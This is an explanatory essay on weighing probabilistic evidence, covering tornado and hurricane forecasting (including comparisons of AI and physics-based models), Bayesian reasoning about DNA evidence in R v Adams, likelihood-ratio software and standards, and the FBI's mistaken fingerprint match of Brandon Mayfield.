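Suppose an official in charge of one of Finley's districts can spend $5,000 on precautions that will save $50,000 if a tornado comes. The precautions are worth taking if the chance of a tornado is above 10%, so she should take them when Finley forecasts a tornado and not otherwise. If officials had done this on all 2,803 occasions, they would have spent $500,000 on precautions and lost $1.15 million in the 23 tornadoes that Finley missed. If they had relied on the forecaster who was right 98.2% of the time, they would never have taken precautions and would have lost $2.55 million. Taking precautions every time would have cost $14 million. Finley's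 forecasts would therefore have saved them $900,000 compared with the other forecaster's, even though his were right less often.

His forecasts would have helped only people whose precautions cost between 0.9% and 28% of the loss they avoided. Below that range, precautions were worth taking whatever the forecast, and above it they weren't justified even when he forecast a tornado. A single household also faced a much smaller risk than its district did, because most tornadoes in a district would miss any given house.

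According to Murphy, a writer named Nichols argued in 1890 that a probability too low to justify an ordinary weather prediction might still justify a tornado warning. By the same reasoning, it can be right to sound a siren at a probability far too low to convict anyone of a crime.

The loss in the formula includes only what protection can save. Most of the economic damage from tornadoes is to buildings, which a few minutes' notice does little to protect. But people can save their lives, often by spending a short time in a cellar, and this is why forecasters accept so many false alarms. If people hear too many, though, they may stop going to the cellar, and the warnings will save fewer lives.

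In 1887, General William Hazen ended the US Army's tornado forecasting because of a belief that predictions would eventually do more harm than tornadoes, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. The next official forecast came in 1948. Five days after a tornado destroyed 117 aircraft at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, two officers noticed a very similar weather pattern and issued a forecast. A second tornado struck the base that evening.

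### American tornado warnings today

The National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to a presentation by Ken Graham (2026). The agency aims for no more than 71% of its warnings to be false alarms. At that rate, about 2,140 of the 2025 warnings would have been false alarms.

The goal is almost the same as Finley's 72%, but today's task is much harder. Finley only had to say whether a tornado would appear somewhere in a large district over several hours. A modern warning covers the likely path of a particular storm.

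The Weather Service also aims to warn of at least 72% of tornadoes, counting a partly warned tornado as a fraction, with an average lead time of at least 13 minutes. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) examined the Service's record up to 2022 and found that it had met the false-alarm goal in nine of the previous 12 years but had consistently missed the detection and lead-time goals since 2011.

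They could not establish why detection had got worse. One explanation, which they take from *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018), is that forecasters tried to reduce false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. If forecasters demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. Whether that was worthwhile depends on the losses the extra warnings would have caused and prevented. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the Weather Service, has no official measure of the lives or money that its warnings save.

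Even the figure for lead time depends on how it is calculated. In December 2022, forecasters in the Dallas–Fort Worth area issued a warning seven minutes after a tornado had touched down. The lead time was zero by the definition the agency gives the public, but officially it was 2.65 minutes, because the agency averages the notice given at each point along a tornado's path. Bewley and colleagues found that this method added about 0.85 minutes to the reported average.

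The criticism has continued. In October 2026, radar showed what appeared to be tornado debris near San Mateo, New Mexico, where there was no warning. Alan Gerard, a meteorologist formerly at the Weather Service, argued in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (2026) that dedicated specialists should issue tornado warnings instead of generalists in the agency's 122 local offices.

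### Hurricane Isaias

Hurricanes develop over days, so forecasters can say much more about where one will go. On 9 October 2026, Hurricane Isaias made landfall near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, as a Category 2 storm. Its winds had peaked at 120 mph, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

Forecasts had differed on where and when Isaias would arrive. The European and American physics-based ensembles favoured a weaker, slower storm that would strike near Louisiana or Mississippi, while AI ensembles favoured a stronger, faster one that would strike Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's AI model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the correct location. The physics-based ensembles placed landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late.

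The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026) reports these comparisons, made by the weather company HurriLab, in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. HurriLab scored each ensemble on how far its forecasts were from the storm's actual position and how closely they agreed with each other. An ensemble scores worse if its forecasts agree on the wrong place than if they are spread around the right one. DeepMind's forecasts did best, followed by the European and American AI ensembles. The physics-based ensembles did much worse, with track errors more than double the average of the past five years.

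DeepMind's model predicted the storm's intensity (the strength of its winds) less well than the official forecast from the US National Hurricane Center, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). The Center's forecasters work from a blend of the best AI and physics-based models, because different storms cause different problems and no model is best at everything. Replacing the blend with DeepMind's model would have given a better track for Isaias but a worse estimate of its intensity.

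### What one storm can show

Isaias is weak evidence about which model is better in general. Suppose a better model would forecast the track more accurately than its rival in 70% of storms, and an equally good one would do so in 50%. A single win then favours the hypothesis that the model is better by a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 (70/50). Even 14 wins in 20 independent storms would raise the ratio only to about 5. The size of the errors adds some information, and the errors for Isaias were large. But forecasts made during one storm are not independent, because a model that misjudges the winds steering the storm may repeat the mistake in every update.

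People may also choose to discuss a storm because a particular model did well in it. A comparison that covers every storm in a season avoids this problem. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reports a comparison that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, compiled from Atlantic and Pacific storms up to 6 September 2026. It ended a month before Isaias, so what happened in October could not have influenced the choice of storms.

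In that comparison, DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than every other publicly available model. It also beat the Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days ahead, as it had at most ranges in 2025. Its intensity forecasts were about as good as the official ones, and an automatic blend that corrects each model's recent errors did best. The season's results agree with those from Isaias on both track and intensity, and they are much better evidence because they cover many storms. The Pacific storms were especially useful, since Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026.

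Good performance at one task is weak evidence of good performance at another. ECMWF's AI model showed great promise in forecasting hurricane tracks in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than the long-term average. The developers introduced a correction in August 2026. In tests on storms from 2025, it cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous size. However, the correction did not yet apply to the AI ensemble that professional forecasters use.

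The average error also doesn't measure how much a forecast changes from one update to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had much smaller track errors than the official ones but at first changed erratically. The Hurricane Center prefers to change its forecast gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy. An emergency manager who has to order an evacuation may value gradual changes, because reversing the order six hours later would be disruptive.

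### Relying on a model without knowing its reasons

DeepMind's success has made some forecasters uneasy, because AI models rely on patterns in past storms rather than physical equations. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," Lowry told Meszaros, adding that forecasters also don't know why the models get one wrong. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said this made him and his colleagues "a little uncomfortable".

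It is reasonable to trust a method on its record alone. Most people don't know how a smoke alarm detects smoke, but they can still rely on one that has passed enough tests. The physics-based ensembles were a day late with Isaias even though their equations are known. For the next ordinary storm, a model with smaller errors over many storms is a better choice than one whose workings are better understood.

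But a method's track record is a guide only to similar cases, and knowing why the method works helps people judge which cases are similar. If forecasters knew which features of a storm the AI model relied on, they could check whether the next storm had them. Otherwise, they have to guess which past storms are comparable to the new one.

Another problem is that an AI model's record from last season may belong to an older version. Lowry points out that developers can improve AI models within months or even weeks, while physics-based models change once a year at most. These frequent updates are one reason AI forecasts have improved so fast. Developers can test a new version on old storms, provided they did not train it on those storms.

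The doubt is greatest for weather more extreme than anything in the historical record. A model that has learned from past weather might fail in such conditions, whereas the equations in a physics-based model still apply to a record-breaking heatwave.

### Judging forecasts only on the disasters that happened

Comparing models only on record-breaking events can make bad forecasts look good. Finley was right on 55% of the 51 occasions when tornadoes occurred. Someone who forecast a tornado in every district every day would have been right on all 51, and the test would have ignored 2,752 false alarms. Forecasters judged only on disasters can improve their results by exaggerating the danger, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

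The same test can make good forecasts look biased. Suppose each day's high is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 °C. The single forecast with the smallest average squared error is 40, which is two degrees too low on days that reach 42. A critic who looked only at those days would conclude that the forecaster underestimates heat, even though the forecasts are right on average over all days.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues. In that study, three AI models that each produce a single forecast underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a built-in difficulty with unprecedented weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that developers trained these models to minimize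 squared error, which teaches them to forecast an average. Even a perfect forecast of the average would underestimate the weather on days chosen for being extreme, and by more on the most extreme days.

A fairer test uses ensembles and examines the probability each gave to a new record. It also includes all the occasions when no record occurred, so that false alarms count.

### Forecasts beyond the historical record

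Van Velthoven and colleagues ran such a test in October 2026 on four AI ensembles and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using forecasts for 2022 made two to ten days ahead. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into large grid squares. For each square and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2021 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model.

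The researchers then scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which measured how good the probabilities of breaking the record were, and with a second proper score that also took account of how far beyond the record the weather might go. They repeated the test with thresholds further and further beyond the record, up to two standard deviations, a measure of how much that month's extreme usually varies from year to year.

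On the second score, the four AI ensembles improved on the physics-based one by these amounts:

| | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, at the old record | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Heat, at the furthest threshold | 55% to 62% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold, at the old record | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |

For wind, three of the four AI ensembles scored better than the physics-based ensemble when the threshold was the old record. The fourth, a small version of Google's GenCast, scored worse throughout. At the highest wind threshold, only one AI ensemble still beat the physics-based one on both scores in forecasts made ten days ahead.

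Surprisingly, the AI ensembles' advantage for heat grew as the thresholds moved further from past weather, partly because the physics-based ensemble gave too many false alarms. Two days ahead, it predicted the most extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Two of the AI ensembles predicted it two to three times as often as it occurred, and the other two predicted it too rarely.

Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but a different one from forecasting the heat that does come. Such extreme heat occurred in only 28 cases, each a single grid square at one time, and several may have belonged to the same heatwave. In those cases, three of the four AI ensembles scored worse than the physics-based one. Twenty-eight cases are too few to settle much, and judging the ensembles on them alone would bring back the forecaster's dilemma. But a hospital with cheap precautions and much to lose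 might reasonably care more about those cases than about the false alarms.

A local record is also a limited test of whether AI models can forecast unprecedented weather. A temperature that has never occurred in one place may be common in another, and the models were trained on weather from all over the world. They may have succeeded in some cases because their training data included similar conditions from elsewhere.

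The results also depended on which weather record the researchers treated as the truth. When they replaced ERA5 with the estimates that ECMWF uses to start its high-resolution forecasts, the number of record-heat cases in 2022 fell from 5,129 to 3,514. Three of the AI ensembles had learned from ERA5 and started their forecasts from it. Against the ECMWF estimates, they generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at the old heat records, though in most cases they moved ahead again at more extreme thresholds. For ordinary temperatures two days ahead, they scored 43% to 61% worse than the physics-based ensemble. The fourth AI ensemble, Google's WeatherNext 2, had been trained further on the ECMWF estimates and started from them, and it scored 31% better than the physics-based ensemble.

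Some of what looks like skill may therefore be agreement with a particular reconstruction of the weather. The old records came from ERA5 in both versions of the test. This may have put the physics-based ensemble at a disadvantage, because its climate differs slightly from ERA5's. Neither reference is a direct measurement, and Van Velthoven and colleagues suggest using weather station readings as an independent check.

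## A DNA match against other evidence: R v Adams

Unlike a forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained, a jury rarely learns whether its verdict was right. It may also have to weigh a scientist's number against testimony that has no number attached, as an English jury did in January 1995 at the trial of Denis Adams for rape.

A prosecution expert testified that Adams's DNA profile matched semen recovered from the victim. The chance that a random, unrelated man would match was 1 in 200 million. Adams also lived in the area, but all the other evidence favoured him. According to the Open University, the victim had described a man aged 20 to 25. Adams was 37, and she put his age at 40 to 42. She did not pick him out at an identity parade and said he didn't look like her attacker. His girlfriend testified that he had been with her at the time of the attack.

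Adams's lawyers feared that the DNA figure would overwhelm this evidence, as the statistician David Balding explains in *Probable cause?* (1997). They therefore called another statistician, Peter Donnelly, to show the jury how to combine all the evidence using Bayes' theorem. Donnelly later described the experience in *Appealing statistics* (2007).

### The defence's calculation

The calculation began with the number of men who might have committed the crime. Dawid (2008), in *Statistics and the Law*, puts the number of local men aged between about 18 and 60 at 150,000, and rounds it up to 200,000 in case the culprit came from elsewhere. Before hearing any evidence, a juror had no reason to suspect Adams more than any other man in this group, so the prior probability of his guilt was 1 in 200,000.

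Each piece of evidence then needed a likelihood ratio. The DNA was certain to match if Adams was guilty and had a 1 in 200 million chance of matching if he was innocent, so the ratio for the match was 200 million.

Donnelly suggested numbers for the other evidence but told jurors to replace them with their own. The chance that the victim would fail to identify Adams was perhaps 10% if he was guilty and 90% if he was innocent, a likelihood ratio of 1/9. The chance that his girlfriend would give him an alibi was perhaps 25% if he was guilty and 50% if he was innocent, a ratio of 1/2. Only the ratios matter, so 40% and 80% for the alibi would have had the same effect.

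Multiplying everything together gives:

posterior odds = 1/199,999 × 200,000,000 × 1/9 × 1/2 = about 55.6

The defence argued that 1 in 20 million, or even 1 in 2 million, might be a more appropriate DNA figure. The table shows the odds of guilt after each step.

| Match probability | After the DNA | After the victim's evidence | After the alibi | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million | 1,000 to 1 for | 111 to 1 for | 55.6 to 1 for | 98% |
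| 1 in 20 million | 100 to 1 for | 11 to 1 for | 5.6 to 1 for | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | 10 to 1 for | 1.1 to 1 for | 1.8 to 1 against | 36% |

The prior offsets a factor of 200,000 in the DNA evidence before the defence evidence is considered, so none of the three match probabilities is as conclusive as it sounds. With a match probability of 1 in 2 million, the odds of guilt are then only 10 to 1, and two fairly weak pieces of defence evidence are enough to reverse them.

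The odds also depend on the other inputs. If a juror thought the culprit could have been any of 2 million men across a wider region, all the odds for guilt would be a tenth as high, and even the prosecution's figure would give only 5.6 to 1. Balding reports that the defence suggested final odds as low as 3 to 1 for guilt. No row of the table gives those odds, so they must come from somewhat different inputs.

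The match probability also depended on the assumption that the culprit was not a relative of Adams. Relatives are more likely than strangers to share a DNA profile. Adams had a half-brother in his twenties, who was closer to the age the victim had described, and nobody tested his DNA.

### Why the Court of Appeal rejected the method

The judge told the jurors that they could use Bayes' theorem if they wished, and they convicted Adams. In April 1996, the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not properly explained what jurors should do if they preferred not to use the theorem. At the retrial, the jurors received calculators and a form with spaces for their own probabilities. They also convicted Adams, and in October 1997 the court dismissed his second appeal.

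The guilty verdicts are consistent with the jurors having used the calculation. Anyone who accepted the prosecution's figure and Donnelly's suggestions would have arrived at a 98% probability of guilt, and might have considered that enough to convict.

In its first judgment, *Regina v Adams*, the court objected that jurors evaluate evidence by applying "their individual common sense and knowledge of the world", not a formula. It also doubted that twelve people could use Bayes' theorem together, because jurors who broadly agreed about the strength of the alibi might still choose different numbers for it, and an average would represent nobody's view. In its second judgment, the court called the approach "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment". It ruled that experts should not encourage juries to put numbers on non-scientific evidence unless a case had special features, though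 experts could still give numbers for DNA.

Dawid replies that common sense is a poor guide to statistical evidence. He concedes that the inputs are partly subjective but expects reasonable people to agree on their order of magnitude. Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, want lawyers and judges to learn the basics of probability instead of keeping it out of court. Balding thinks the best outcome might be for lawyers and experts to understand the rules of probability well enough to present evidence more clearly, without necessarily teaching those rules to jurors.

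The court was right that "10%" is an artificial way to express a victim saying "that isn't him". But jurors who refuse to choose a number still have to decide how much her words count against the DNA, and they may disagree about that just as much. They also don't need to average their numbers, because they can check whether the conclusion holds for every number that any of them finds reasonable. With a match probability of 1 in 2 million, the defence evidence would have to favour guilt by a combined ratio of nearly 5 to bring the probability of guilt up to 98%. No juror could reasonably think that an alibi and a failed identification made Adams more likely to be guilty.

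The court soon recommended a simpler method. In *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, a July 1996 case about a different Adams, it explained that the significance of a DNA match depends critically on what else is known about the suspect. Under the approach that followed, a judge can tell jurors how many people are likely to match. If the match probability is 1 in 20 million and Britain has 60 million people, about three others should have the same profile, and the jury must decide from the other evidence whether the defendant is the guilty one. This applies Bayes' theorem without anyone having to mention a formula. The reference class is the whole country, and the odds are 1 to 3 before the jury considers the other evidence.

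### The prosecutor's fallacy

Counting people also helps jurors avoid the prosecutor's fallacy. In 1993, the Court of Appeal overturned Andrew Deen's conviction partly because prosecution witnesses had committed this fallacy. They had confused a 1 in 3 million chance of finding the DNA evidence if he was innocent with a 1 in 3 million chance that he was innocent.

Aitken and Taroni illustrate the mistake with an example that the statistician John Darroch gave to an Australian inquiry. A town has 20,000 men who could have committed a rape, including 200 miners. The culprit left a trace that is found on every miner and no one else. Only 1% of the innocent men carry the trace (199 out of 19,999), but 199 of the 200 men who carry it are innocent. A man with the trace therefore has only a 0.5% chance of being guilty.

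The fallacy gives roughly the right answer when the prior probability of guilt is 50%, so someone who commits it is treating the defendant as equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the scientist testifies. The prosecution in Adams was careful to avoid this mistake. With a match probability of 1 in 2 million, the fallacy would have put the chance that Adams was innocent at 1 in 2 million, whereas the DNA and the prior together put it at 1 in 11.

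### From the source of a trace to the crime

Even a correct calculation may give only the probability that the defendant is the source of the DNA, not the probability that he is guilty. In Adams, both sides accepted that the semen came from the rapist, so identifying its source would identify the culprit. In many other cases, identifying the source of the DNA would not establish who committed the crime.

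The Forensic Science Regulator distinguishes four levels of question. Suppose police find DNA matching a suspect's on a knife used in a stabbing. The sub-source question is whose DNA it is, and the source question is whose blood or other material it came from. The activity question is whether the suspect stabbed the victim. The offence question, such as whether the stabbing was unlawful, is for the court.

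The likelihood ratio can be much lower for what a suspect did than for whose DNA was found. The DNA on a knife might be a billion times more probable if it came from the suspect than if it came from a stranger. But he may say that he cooked with the knife the day before. If the chance of finding his DNA is 80% given that he stabbed the victim and 60% given that he only cooked, the ratio is about 1.3. The Regulator encourages experts to address activities where they can, using experiments on how traces transfer between objects and how long they last.

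Dawid describes a case in which people overlooked even the question of whose DNA had been found. Britain hanged James Hanratty for murder in 1962. In 1998 police decided to test items from the case, and scientists found a DNA profile with a frequency of 1 in 2.5 million on a handkerchief that had been around the gun and on a rape victim's underwear. Press reports suggested that there was only a 1 in 2.5 million chance that Hanratty was not the killer, although nobody yet had a sample of his DNA to compare. Tests on his mother and brother gave a likelihood ratio of perhaps 440. Officials exhumed his body in 2001, and scientists then found a full match, which raised the ratio to 2.5 million. His defenders argued that the items had been contaminated in storage, but the court disagreed. Dawid notes that DNA from sexual contact cannot by itself prove rape, let alone the murder of someone else.

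### Who supplies the prior

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes how the expert usually supplies the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds, since a DNA expert has no special knowledge of alibis or eyewitnesses. The expert can then state the strength of the DNA evidence without taking a position on guilt. The Regulator also wants forensic units to keep irrelevant information, such as a suspect's previous convictions, from the expert because it could bias the analysis.

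The expert still needs to know what each side claims. Aitken and Taroni discuss a 1992 murder in Hamilton, New Zealand. A witness saw a man of Maori appearance running away, and police arrested a Maori man whom the witness identified. If the suspect says he was the man running away but not the murderer, nothing is known about the murderer's ethnicity, and the expert should use DNA frequencies for New Zealand as a whole. If he says the witness mistook him for someone else, the murderer was probably Maori, and the expert should use frequencies for Maori people. The reference class, and so the likelihood ratio, depends on the defence's account.

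Some critics argue that likelihood ratios take over the jury's role and conflict with the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci, in *Algorithms on Trial* (2025), replies that they misunderstand the ratio, which does not specify how probable guilt was before the evidence. The critics have still identified a real risk, because jurors may mistake a ratio of a million for million-to-one odds of guilt.

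### How software weighs mixed DNA

A sample from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. At each tested point in the DNA, called a marker, a person has two variants, one from each parent. Laboratory equipment shows each variant as a peak. In a mixture, one person's peaks can hide another's, and faint peaks may not appear.

Suppose a swab contains DNA from a victim with variants 12 and 14 and from one unknown man. The equipment shows peaks at 12 and 14 and a small one at 15. Ignoring stray DNA, the man must have at least one 15, and there are three possibilities for his other variant. These are invented figures:

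| The man's variants | Chance of these peaks | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 60% | 1% |
| 15 with 12 or 14 | 30% | 4% |
| 15 and one that failed to appear | 10% | 14% |

For a suspect with 14 and 15, the chance of these peaks is 30% if he is the contributor. If an unknown man is the contributor, the chance is an average over all men, 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 3.2%. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 3.2, or about 9.4. For a suspect with 15 and 17, the ratio would be only 3.1, because his 17 would have had to disappear.

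Ten independent markers, each with a ratio of 9.4, would give a combined ratio of about 5 billion. Some markers can also have a ratio below 1, which counts against the hypothesis. In a paternity case described by Dawid, 12 markers had ratios from 0.25 to 6.04, which multiplied to 1,303.

Real programs compare far more combinations. They account for stray DNA, degraded DNA and "stutter", a small false peak that the copying process creates next to a real one. Sallavaci reports that they can routinely handle mixtures of DNA from up to four people, and some can handle five or six. But the analyst chooses the number of contributors and the two propositions, so the result still depends on human judgement.

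### Testing the ratios

Scientists can test the software by preparing mixtures from known people and calculating ratios for those people and for others who did not contribute. If the ratios are well calibrated, a ratio of about 100 should occur 100 times as often among contributors as among non-contributors.

Non-contributors should receive ratios of 1,000 or higher at most a thousandth as often as contributors do. So even if every contributor received such a ratio, no more than 1 in 1,000 non-contributors should. If 1 in 200 did, the software would be overstating the evidence. A laboratory would need billions of non-contributors to test ratios in the billions directly, so confidence in those ratios rests mainly on the genetic model.

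Statisticians often summarize the results with the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

penalty for a contributor = log₂(1 + 1/ratio)

penalty for a non-contributor = log₂(1 + ratio)

The software's score is the mean of its average penalty for contributors and its average penalty for non-contributors. Software that always gave a likelihood ratio of 1 would score 1, and perfect software would score 0. A ratio of 1,000 adds almost no penalty for a contributor but a penalty of about 10 for a non-contributor. Like the Brier score for rain forecasts, this score is based on a proper scoring rule and reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. Another measure, devPAV, assesses calibration alone. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) cites research on both measures and addresses the especially difficult problem of a match on a type so rare that it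 is missing from the reference database.

Software that works well on two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA may do worse on four-person mixtures with very little. In 2020, the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board published ASB 018, a standard for validating this software. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) argues that studies can comply with the standard and still provide too little assurance. A judge who knows only that a laboratory complied therefore does not know whether it tested mixtures like the one in the case.

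### What the standards require

In June 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21043-4, which covers interpretation in every forensic discipline, whether experts use software or their own judgement. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025) requires laboratories to have documented methods that suit their purpose, and to justify and record any departure from them. It only recommends that validation studies support these methods, using "should" where the other requirements use "shall". *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) explains how to follow the standard while also testing and calibrating methods under casework conditions.

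The Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, published in January 2026, is more specific about numbers. Experts with good, relevant data should report a likelihood ratio to two significant figures, or one if it is below 10. If the data are limited, they should give only an order of magnitude and a phrase from this scale:

| Likelihood ratio | How probable the observations are if A rather than B is true |
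|---|---|
| About 1 to 3 | No more probable |
| 3 to 10 | Slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Very much more probable |

Experts who rely only on experience must say so and use the words without a number. Nobody should then convert the words into a number, since that would imply precision that the experts' judgment doesn't have.

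Evidence described by the highest phrase on the scale can still leave guilt improbable. With Adams's prior of 1 in 200,000, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5,000 would raise the probability of guilt to only 2.4%.

The guidance also calls for "calibration" of experts, meaning how closely an expert's opinions agree with other experts' opinions or with the truth. Agreement with other experts is much weaker evidence of reliability than agreement with the truth, because the experts may all have learned the same mistake. The Regulator prefers tests with known answers, ideally given without the experts knowing they are being tested.

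People have long disagreed about how much data an expert needs before giving a likelihood ratio. In R v T, the Court of Appeal allowed a murder appeal that concerned an expert's use of these ratios for shoe marks. StatsChat's *The use of Bayes’ Theorem in jeopardy in the United Kingdom?* (2011) describes an editorial in which statisticians and forensic scientists protested against the ruling.

### Can one number hide uncertainty?

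Statisticians also disagree about whether an expert should give a single likelihood ratio or a range. Suppose a juror in Adams thought the three match probabilities equally likely to be right. Their average is about 1 in 5.4 million, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5.4 million and final odds of 1.5 to 1 for guilt. (Averaging the three ratios instead would give 74 million, which is wrong because the juror needs the average chance that an innocent man would match.)

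Supporters of a single number argue that it already includes the uncertainty. They see a probability as personal, as *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) puts it, and dependent on what a person knows. In their view, our juror has considered all three figures and needs only the resulting number to work out how probable guilt is.

But the juror might not have given the three figures equal weight. And someone who heard only "5.4 million" could not tell that the answer might be anywhere from 36% to 98%, or that better DNA data could settle the matter. At a 2024 workshop summarized in *Communicating Forensic Findings* (Koch, 2025), the statistician Hal Stern argued that any assessment of forensic evidence should include its level of uncertainty. A statement of principles from the Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematical research centre in Cambridge,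 recommends including uncertainty about the model in the calculation where possible and explaining it in words otherwise.

A sensible report would therefore give a single ratio for the calculation and show how much it changes under other reasonable assumptions. It should also cover laboratory errors. If a laboratory wrongly reported a match once in 100,000 comparisons, the ratio could not be much above 100,000, however rare the profile.

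### Is "beyond reasonable doubt" a probability?

In England and the United States, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the law gives no percentage. One way to find one is to compare the harm of the two possible mistakes, as with storm warnings. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict when:

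probability of guilt > 10 × probability of innocence

This means a probability above 10/11, or 91%. At that threshold, though, 1 in 11 of the people whom juries barely convicted would be innocent. Dawid thinks 91% is hardly proof beyond reasonable doubt, but that 98% might be. A juror who required 98% would treat a wrongful conviction as 49 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

A high probability of guilt may still not be enough to convict someone. In a well-known thought experiment, blurred footage shows 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard attacking a guard while one stands aside, and nobody can tell which one. Each prisoner has a 96% chance of being guilty, but most people think it would be wrong to convict any of them on this evidence alone.

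The footage would look the same whichever prisoner had stood aside. It shows only that each man belongs to a group whose members are mostly guilty, and the innocent man could have done nothing to make it show that he was the one who stood aside. This is a better reason not to convict than the fact that convicting all 25 would certainly punish an innocent man. Courts that convicted whenever guilt was 98% probable would also punish an innocent person sooner or later, so that reason would rule out almost every conviction.

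DNA evidence is also statistical, but if Adams was innocent, his profile would almost certainly not have matched. This helps to explain why a court might accept a DNA match as the main evidence against someone but refuse to convict a prisoner from the yard. But an innocent man's profile would almost certainly not match even with a match probability of 1 in 2 million, which made the probability of Adams's guilt only 36%, so a conviction also needs a high probability of guilt.

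## A mistaken fingerprint match: Brandon Mayfield and the Madrid bombing

Unlike the DNA expert in the Adams case, who gave the jury a match probability, fingerprint examiners have traditionally named one person as the source of a print. In 2004, the FBI expected its examiners to be 100% certain before they named anyone. That May, it arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, over a fingerprint that another man had left on a plastic bag in Spain.

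### From a plastic bag to an arrest

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Near one of the stations, Spanish police found a stolen van containing a blue plastic bag of detonators. The FBI received images of the two fingerprints on the bag that were clear enough to be useful. In 2006, the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) published a report reconstructing what the FBI did with one of them.

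Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked seven features of the print and ran a computer search of databases covering more than 47 million people. The search produced lists of up to 20 similar prints, and the print of Mayfield's left index finger was fourth on one of them. The FBI had his fingerprints because police had arrested him as a teenager over a car burglary, but he was not convicted. Green concluded that Mayfield had made the print and, following the unit's normal practice, did not compare the remaining candidates on the list.

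John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, verified the match, and Michael Wieners, a unit chief, agreed. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but both said they didn't have time for a proper comparison.

Agents then watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office. They learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, but they found nothing connecting him with the bombing and no sign that he had recently been abroad. One agent remarked that if he was guilty, he was "one cool customer". By mid-April, the FBI was leaning towards the theory that he had touched the bag in America and somebody else had taken it to Spain. The lack of other evidence should have made the investigators less confident of the match. But no evidence can lower a probability of 100%, so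 anyone certain of a match can only explain away the evidence against it.

On 13 April, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was "negativo". The FBI Laboratory reaffirmed the match within two days, before finding out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. Wieners flew to Madrid the following week. The Spanish examiners had found eight points of similarity, but the upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield's finger. Wieners told them this part came from a separate touch, and they agreed to look again.

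The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, fearing that press reports would prompt him to flee. On 19 May Kenneth Moses, an outside expert whom Mayfield's own lawyers had selected, testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it came from the right middle finger of an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield on 20 May, after two weeks in custody, and the FBI later apologized. Its examiners at first declared the print worthless for identification. According to Wieners, they did so partly because a colleague could make it fit either man. In July they identified the print as Daoud's.

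### How examiners compare fingerprints

The ridges on a finger form a general pattern, such as a loop or a whorl. Examiners pay most attention to the places where a ridge ends or splits in two, which they call points. According to DOJ OIG's background chapter on fingerprints, a full print may have 75 to 175 points, but a print from a crime scene often shows only a small part of the finger. Pressure, a creased surface or the powder that makes the print visible can distort it, so a ridge that ends on the finger may seem to split in the print.

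The FBI and many other laboratories compare fingerprints using a method called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. In the analysis, the examiner decides whether the crime-scene print is clear enough to use and notes its features. She then compares it with a known print from the suspect. In the evaluation, she identifies the suspect as the source, excludes him or calls the comparison inconclusive. If she identifies him, a second examiner checks her conclusion.

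Every step requires judgement. In 2004 the FBI didn't require a fixed number of points to agree, only that the agreement be "sufficient". A single difference ruled out a match unless the examiner had a valid explanation for it, but the examiner decided which explanations were valid. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020), in *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?*, found that most disagreements are about whether a print has enough detail to support a conclusion.

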